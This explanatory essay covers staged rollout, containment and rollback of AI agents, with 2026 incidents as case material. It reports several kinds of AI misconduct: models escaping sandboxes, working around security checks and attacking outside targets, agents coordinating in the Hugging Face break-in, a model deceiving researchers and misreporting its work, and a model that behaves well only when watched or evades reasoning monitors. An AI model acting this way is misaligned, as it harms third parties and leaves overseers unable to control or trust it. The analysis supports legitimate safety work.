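A small release may go unattacked because an attack wouldn't pay. Suppose an attack on a payment agent costs $50,000 to develop, works on 5% of the agents and yields $20 from each of those. Against 1,000 agents it would earn $1,000, too little to justify developing it. It becomes profitable only above 50,000 agents. A rollout could therefore pass through several stages without an attack and then suddenly attract them, although the agent is no more vulnerable than before.

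An attacker's persistence matters as well as their motive. In OpenAI's automated tests of hidden instructions in outside content, the share of attacks that its models resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 18 to have an even chance of succeeding at least once at the lower rate, and about 330 at the higher one. That is a large improvement, but a program can make 330 attempts quickly, and real attackers may need fewer because they learn from their failures.

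OpenAI tests against attackers that adjust their approach over several turns. The model passes only if it resists every one of a set number of attempts. This is a better gate than an average success rate because an operator can increase the number of attempts as the agent becomes more valuable. OpenAI hadn't used these attackers in training, so the result is more informative about new attacks.

Attackers have little to gain from a small release, so an operator can pay outsiders to look for weaknesses. A $50,000 reward makes a pilot with 1,000 users worth attacking, and the successful attacker reports the weakness instead of exploiting it. The reward has to keep pace with what a criminal could earn after the wider release.

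### Agents that meet each other

In a 1% release, an agent mostly deals with people and older software. If encounters are random, the fraction of encounters in which both sides use the new version is the square of that version's share. That is one encounter in 10,000 at 1%, one in 100 at 10%, and one in four at 50%.

An agent might reserve three appointments at a clinic and cancel two after checking its user's calendar. A few such agents cause little trouble, but if every patient has one, most of the clinic's schedule may be filled with appointments nobody intends to keep. A comparison with the control group would also understate the shortage, because the agents' bookings leave fewer appointments for that group too.

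After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI began developing tests for unplanned communication between agents. On difficult hacking tasks similar to those in that incident, 43% of a sample of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs included speculation about other agents and possible contact with them. For Astra the figure was under 4%, and it arguably attempted contact in 0.2% of cases.

In another test, an agent doing a browsing task could find a message board with instructions to act improperly, such as by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% of runs and never followed the instructions. OpenAI notes that its measurements leave out communication between agents working for the same user in the same program, though it had noticed such communication in internal testing.

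A test on a prepared message board can show how one agent responds to bad instructions, but not what thousands of agents might do together. An operator can learn more by releasing the new version to everyone in a small, self-contained place before releasing it to a small share of users everywhere. If all the patients and staff in one clinic network use the new agent, most encounters between agents there will involve only the new version, even though the network accounts for less than 1% of total use. The operator can then compare that network with similar ones.

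### Agents that behave well only while restricted

Operators who stage a rollout assume that an agent's behaviour under early restrictions is evidence of how it will behave later. This assumption fails if the agent behaves well only while it is watched or restricted. Such an agent would pass every early stage and cause harm only after the operators had relaxed control.

In probability terms, a clean record changes the operator's opinion as follows:

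odds after = odds before × (chance of a clean record if safe ÷ chance of a clean record if unsafe)

Suppose the operator is 90% sure that the agent is safe, which gives odds of 9 to 1. If an unsafe agent would have only a one in ten chance of a clean record, a clean record raises the odds to 90 to 1. But if an unsafe agent always behaves well during the early stages, a clean record is equally likely whether or not the agent is safe, so the odds stay at 9 to 1 however many tasks those stages include.

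Even without a plan to deceive anyone, the agent may have learned during training to be careful in situations that look like tests and less careful elsewhere. The reverse can also happen. OpenAI points out that a model may be careless because it mistakenly believes it is in a toy environment.

Current models often recognise tests. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that examined Astra for deception and sabotage, found that the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Because of this and the limited testing time, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests weren't substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

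The British government's AI Security Institute had similar difficulty interpreting bad results. In simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked such targets in two of 500. Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. The exercise overstates the danger if Astra attacked only because it had identified the targets as fake, but the institute couldn't yet tell whether that was the reason.

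None of this proves that Astra behaves worse in real use. When OpenAI excluded the replayed coding tasks in which either model had mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. However, this check would miss cases in which a model recognized the test but didn't write that down.

On 9 September 2026, six days after publishing its results for Astra, OpenAI added a caution that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The caution applies even to the most encouraging results, such as the hacking test in which Astra never attacked the surrounding computers. OpenAI calls that test limited evidence about other tasks because it used only two planted services and unusually hard problems.

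Supporters of gradual release reply that early stages can still reveal most faults, because most occur whether or not the agent is restricted. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI argued that evaluations can't catch everything and that real use helps reveal subtle or emerging problems. Supporters add that an agent is less likely to recognise a live canary than an invented test, because it is doing ordinary work for ordinary users, and that limiting exposure contains harm even when the operator learns nothing from a clean record.

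These are good reasons to keep using stages, but they don't answer the objection when the next stage removes the restriction that may have kept the agent well behaved. An operator can reduce the problem by removing one restriction at a time and continuing to monitor the agent. OpenAI has done part of this by monitoring all customer work with Astra that involves tools. Monitoring can reveal a change in behaviour after it begins, but one failure may be too many if nobody can undo the action. Before letting an agent take such actions alone, the operator needs evidence that doesn't depend on how the agent behaved in earlier stages.

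## Containing, stopping and reversing a rollout

Some harms will get past every test and early stage, so each stage needs a way to limit the damage. The operator needs boundaries that the agent can't cross, triggers set in advance, a person or system with authority to stop the agent, and an earlier version to return to.

### What a stage needs

The damage from a faulty release depends on how long it keeps running:

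harmful actions before the stop = failure rate × tasks per hour × (hours to notice + hours to decide + hours to shut down)

At full scale, the hypothetical nationwide prescription agent handles about 1,400 requests an hour. Suppose a bad update makes one renewal in ten dangerous. Staff take six hours to notice, managers take 12 to decide what to do, and the shutdown takes one. By then the agent has issued about 2,600 dangerous renewals, or 26 if only 1% of requests went to the new version. An operator that decided beforehand when to stop a rollout could save most of the 12 hours and reduce the full-scale total to about 1,000.

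A trigger is a condition that stops or narrows the release. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends that each mandatory check have a defined input, a clear meaning for pass and fail, a version number, an owner, and an action to take on failure. For the prescription agent, the engineer on duty might return all patients to the earlier version if pharmacists query more than 2% of the last 500 renewals. The paper also advises against relying only on a trained classifier to prevent unacceptable violations. Removing an agent's access to a database is safer than using a second model to detect improper access.

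The engineer must be able to stop the rollout without finding an executive first. Stopping a product loses the company money, so its own staff may hesitate. It helps if somebody outside the company can also order a stop, as California's motor vehicle department did with Waymo's freeway service. The operator should also rehearse returning to the earlier version, because that version may not be able to read patients' records if the new one has changed how it stores them.

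### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

CrowdStrike makes software that monitors business computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024, the company sent a small file of new detection rules to Windows machines running the software. The rules required 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing input, Windows crashed, and many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

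Microsoft estimated that the file had disabled 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. They included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected machines that hadn't yet downloaded it, but many of the others couldn't stay on long enough to receive the correction, so technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the file by hand.

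CrowdStrike already released its main program in stages, and cautious customers could stay a version or two behind. It didn't apply these controls to its rule files, so even those customers received the faulty file at once. An automatic check should have rejected the file, but the check also had a bug. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the machines it eventually disabled and waited an hour, the file would have crashed about 85,000 computers, and the crashes would have been obvious within minutes.

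CrowdStrike later introduced staged deployment for these files, beginning with a canary, and gave customers more control over when they receive them. Staging leaves some machines exposed to new attacks for longer because the new rules reach them later, but an hour's delay is minor compared with days of repairs.

Operators often change an agent's instructions, tool lists and safety filters without replacing the model, and these changes can seem too minor to stage. For example, one instruction that made Claude Code's answers shorter also made the agent slightly worse at its work.

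### Why rollback is weaker for agents

Returning an agent to its earlier version prevents new mistakes but leaves the old ones in place. With a web page, the same step usually repairs the fault, because visitors can reload the page. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* warns that rollback restores an agent's configuration, but that some actions in the outside world can't be undone.

| What the agent did | What is left after rollback | What the operator can still do | What would have helped beforehand |
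|---|---|---|---|
| Sent an email | The recipient has read it | Send a correction | A short delay before sending |
| Paid an invoice | The money is in someone else's account | Ask for it back | A daily limit, and a delay for new payees |
| Deleted a file | Nothing, if there was no copy | Restore a backup | Keeping deleted files for 30 days |
| Renewed a prescription | The patient may have taken the medicine | Call the patient and the pharmacy | A short first supply |
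| Published data | Other people may have copied it | Remove the original | A person's approval |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a mild case. An internal model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user had told it to post results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions to submit entries on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already read it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, and an AI agent from another company built on it. This caused no harm because the model had published a useful idea. If it had published a list of patients, closing the entry would not have undone the disclosure.

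#### Compensating actions

A compensating action offsets an earlier one, as a refund offsets a mistaken charge. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) describes a general method in which programmers split a long job into steps and write a compensating step for each. If the job fails partway, the system runs the compensating steps for the completed work in reverse order. Suppose an agent arranging an operation reserves the theatre, books an anaesthetist and notifies the patient, then finds that no bed is free. The system tells the patient that the operation is off, releases the anaesthetist and frees the theatre.

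Compensating actions, which try to undo what the agent did, don't always put things back as they were. For example, a patient may already have taken a week off work before the mistake is corrected. Compensation can also fail. If a job has five steps and each compensating step independently works 95% of the time, all five will work only 77% of the time. The operator needs a record of every action the agent took and whom it affected, stored where the agent can't change it. A person or the earlier version should carry out the compensation, since the faulty version may repeat its mistake.

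Zhao and colleagues offer a useful standard for deciding when a rollback has worked. In their example of the faulty payment service, recovery is complete only when the service meets its targets again and the backlog in connected systems has returned to an acceptable level. By the same standard, the operator of a prescription agent hasn't recovered from a bad release until it has contacted every patient with a doubtful renewal.

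#### Limits on irreversible actions

An operator can also make actions reversible for longer by delaying when they take effect. Suppose an agent makes $100,000 of payments a day and a fault sends a tenth of the money to the wrong accounts. If staff take two days to notice, $20,000 is lost. With a one-day hold on every payment, they can still cancel the second day's misdirected payments, and the loss is $10,000. With a two-day hold they lose nothing, but every correct payment also arrives two days late.

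A hold should last about as long as the operator usually takes to notice a fault. Where a delay would be dangerous, as with an agent that orders blood for emergency surgery, the operator can instead limit quantities or keep requiring a person's approval. A cap on total amounts also limits the damage from faults that nobody notices during the hold.

#### Published weights

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, can run the model. A developer that publishes the weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, can no longer roll the model back or restrict who uses it. The developer can publish a safer version later, but people can keep using the old one, and they can remove safeguards.

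A developer that intends to publish a model's weights can still stage the release by running the model on its own servers first. Publication deserves the strictest gate, because the developer can't stop or reverse the rollout afterward. The developer also loses control of the weights if they are stolen, so containment depends on security too.

### Corrections short of withdrawal

Stopping a model altogether is one of several possible corrections. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, set out a range for developers that discover a danger after release:

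- They can restrict particular users, or allow only approved ones.
- They can limit how often people use the model.
- They can remove a capability or feature, such as an agent's access to the web.
- They can prohibit certain uses.
- They can shut the model down.

A narrow correction is easier to make early. A company that can remove an agent's web access for a day can act on a suspicion of danger, but it may wait until it is certain if its only option is to shut the agent off. Developers and regulators have also made stronger corrections. OpenAI reversed a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, Anthropic briefly withdrew Fable 5 on a government order, and California suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

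O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers keep control over access to their models, set up teams to plan these corrections, and warn business customers that corrections may happen. Customers need this warning because withdrawing a model can itself cause harm. If a hospital's appointment system depends on a model, the hospital needs a fallback before the developer removes the model, and the developer should know which customers a withdrawal would endanger.

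Their framework covers models that customers reach through the developer's servers. It doesn't cover published weights, where the developer can't enforce most of these restrictions. It also addresses models already available to customers, but some of the worst containment failures in 2026 happened earlier, during training, testing and internal use.

### Failures of containment in 2026

#### OpenAI's long-running model

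OpenAI gave a limited number of its staff a model designed to work alone for very long periods. When a restriction blocked earlier models, they had usually stopped and returned to the user. This one often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways out of its isolated environment, or sandbox. In one task, it escaped and then published a contest entry. In another, it deliberately worked around a security check and told the user it was doing so.

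OpenAI had been monitoring the work and paused internal access. Its existing tests had missed these failures, partly because they were designed for shorter tasks. OpenAI built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. Its earlier controls had judged actions one at a time, but a series of acceptable actions could add up to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI therefore added a monitor that examines the whole series and can pause the session until the user has looked at it.

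To check the changes, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command to end every program the model had permission to end on its machine. The command did nothing only because it timed out, so it would have been fairer to rate its severity by what it would have done if it had run.

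OpenAI then restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious evasion of safeguards for several weeks. The company considers the episode an argument for gradual deployment, which is partly right because the problems appeared while few people had the model. But the sandbox had failed, and the public entry caused no harm mainly because of its contents. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* that a model searching for a way out is already a serious warning, even if it doesn't find one.

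#### The break-in at Hugging Face

On the day it published that account, OpenAI linked its own agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. An unreleased research model being tested for hacking ability did most of the damage, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol were also involved.

The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from each other. They shared an internal service that supplied them with software, however, and that service had its own connection to the internet. Once agents had misused it, both boundaries failed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the main events:

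| Date | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know what the team had found |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents brought the shared service down | Staff closed a known weakness, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests |
| 11–12 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | The tests continued |
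| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | OpenAI didn't yet know that its agents were involved |
| 19–20 July | A security alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff began stopping the tests and found the connection |

OpenAI briefly stopped the tests in July. But it treated the event as an ordinary security problem and outage, so the tests restarted before anyone in charge understood that agents had been cooperating. A rule for stopping should therefore also set conditions for restarting. Here it might have required staff to explain why the service had failed and who had been using it.

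The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. They also broke into OpenAI's research systems and an application that a customer was running at Modal, a cloud company. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data or products. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) counted four services besides Hugging Face, all unnamed. Some agents copied private test data into a public collection, another action that stopping them couldn't undo.

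OpenAI had left its usual safeguards off to measure what the models could do. It later found that the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT can reduce a model's tendency to attack its surroundings in this test by a factor of more than 100. Its monitors of the models' written reasoning weren't running on the test either. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. However, engineers improved those monitors after studying this incident, and the next incident may look different.

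The test also made misbehaviour by the agents more likely. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. The agents rarely gave up. OpenAI now trains its models to report a broken or impossible task, ask for clarification or stop. Some agents in the same test had refused to join the attack.

OpenAI changed its boundaries so that a single break-in shouldn't give an agent access to the internet or other internal networks. It also wrote clearer rules on who must respond to a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new procedure for the most serious alerts. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects the activity. If staff can't show within another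 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which would have helped in early July. An hour is still a long time for an agent that works without breaks, and the hour begins only when the monitoring detects something. OpenAI plans to make shutdown fully automatic for severe cases. It estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

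#### Anthropic's evaluations

Anthropic had similar failures. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, as Anadolu Agency reported. The tests dated back to April. One of the models had published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems.

A test of hacking ability needs a boundary that doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. If the agent can reach the real internet, it may attack a real company because it believes the company is part of the exercise. Up to about three months passed between the tests and the disclosure, which shows why operators should check the targets in their logs, as well as the score, soon after each test.

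### A monitor that halts tasks

OpenAI applied some of what it had learned to the public release of GPT-6 Astra. Classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and stop whatever looks suspicious. In ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the user may be asked to review the action before the agent continues. When another company's software uses Astra directly, the task stops.

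The monitor is one of the safeguards that OpenAI expected to interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks. Such mistakes are hard to avoid when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose an agent does something unauthorised in one task in 10,000, and the monitor catches 95% of those cases but also stops one legitimate task in 1,000. In a million tasks, it would stop 95 that involved unauthorised actions and about 1,000 legitimate ones, so about 11 in 12 of the halted tasks would be legitimate. OpenAI hasn't published the real figures.

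Frequent false alarms may also lead users to approve actions by habit. A sudden stop can also do damage. If an agent is moving a clinic's appointments to a new system, stopping it halfway leaves some appointments in the old system and some in the new one. The operator has to define a safe place to stop for each kind of job, just as a driverless car needs a safe place to stop outside the freeway lanes.

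Despite these drawbacks, automatic stopping is reasonable for an agent with Astra's hacking skills, because a mistaken pause usually delays work by minutes, while a missed attack could disable someone else's systems. A less sensitive monitor would be enough for an agent that drafts letters.

### Pauses in training

A developer can also stop work before a model is ready for release. After the break-in, OpenAI suspended research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored restricted access fairly quickly, then examined each kind of work separately. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and delayed its largest planned run for longer. Smaller training runs and product work continued.

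OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August under new security requirements, while some small experimental runs stayed on hold. On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI said it had contained the incident, and it paused training of its most capable models again.

This time OpenAI removed all internet access from the training environment, then set teams of AI agents to attack the new defences. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company's admission that these agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across boundaries. After repairs, OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. It published its account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October.

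The exercise was a much better basis for restarting than the repairs of early July, because somebody had tried to break the new boundaries before OpenAI relied on them. But OpenAI reported only that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so a harder route may exist. Testing with its strongest current models also can't show what a stronger successor would find.

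The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found several other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they said they hadn't verified the repairs. By then OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, so the publicly named incidents are a small part of the total.

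A model trained offline will first have access to the live internet during early deployment, so the early stages of a rollout have to supply evidence that training used to provide. This is a drawback, but for models that have repeatedly broken out of their test environments, early deployment is probably a better place than training to gather that evidence, provided that there are few early users and the monitors are on.

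OpenAI has committed to slowing or stopping work when it can't make a system safe enough, but the commitment includes no measurable threshold, and both pauses followed incidents. The company has set some triggers in advance, though. When it decided on 7 August that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, it extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

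In late September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company wasn't satisfied with how well the model stayed within its authorised scope or how it told users about its work. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relayed reports that the model had also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

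When an agent exceeds its authority, a misleading report makes matters worse because it delays both stopping the agent and any compensation. If the agent reports honestly, its user can start repairing the damage. OpenAI decided before release, so it had nothing to repair for customers, who could keep using GPT-6 Astra.

Researchers quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the halt. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared it to a carmaker holding back a vehicle whose brakes sometimes fail, but added that the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of Oxford argued that such decisions shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of Sheffield wanted governments to set enforceable limits.

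OpenAI's later release of GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, supports the demand for outside review. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes the company's finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This problem is close to one of the two reasons for holding back GPT-6.1. The new model was also better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests, and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

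OpenAI may have had good reasons to release GPT-6.2. The comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-6.2 could still be much better than the cancelled GPT-6.1, and OpenAI says it added its strongest safeguards yet. But it hasn't published the standard that GPT-6.1 failed and GPT-6.2 passed, so outsiders can't tell whether the model itself improved enough or passed because of the safeguards.

By December 2026, most of what OpenAI had stopped was running again in some form:

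| What OpenAI stopped | What followed |
|---|---|
| Internal use of the long-running model | Limited access, restored some weeks before 20 July |
| Reinforcement learning on models intended for release, after the break-in | Training again after two weeks |
| Its largest planned training run | Restarted on 28 August |
| Training and internal use of its most capable models, from 20 September | Resumed on 1 October without internet access |
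| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled, with GPT-6.2 Astra released on 17 November |
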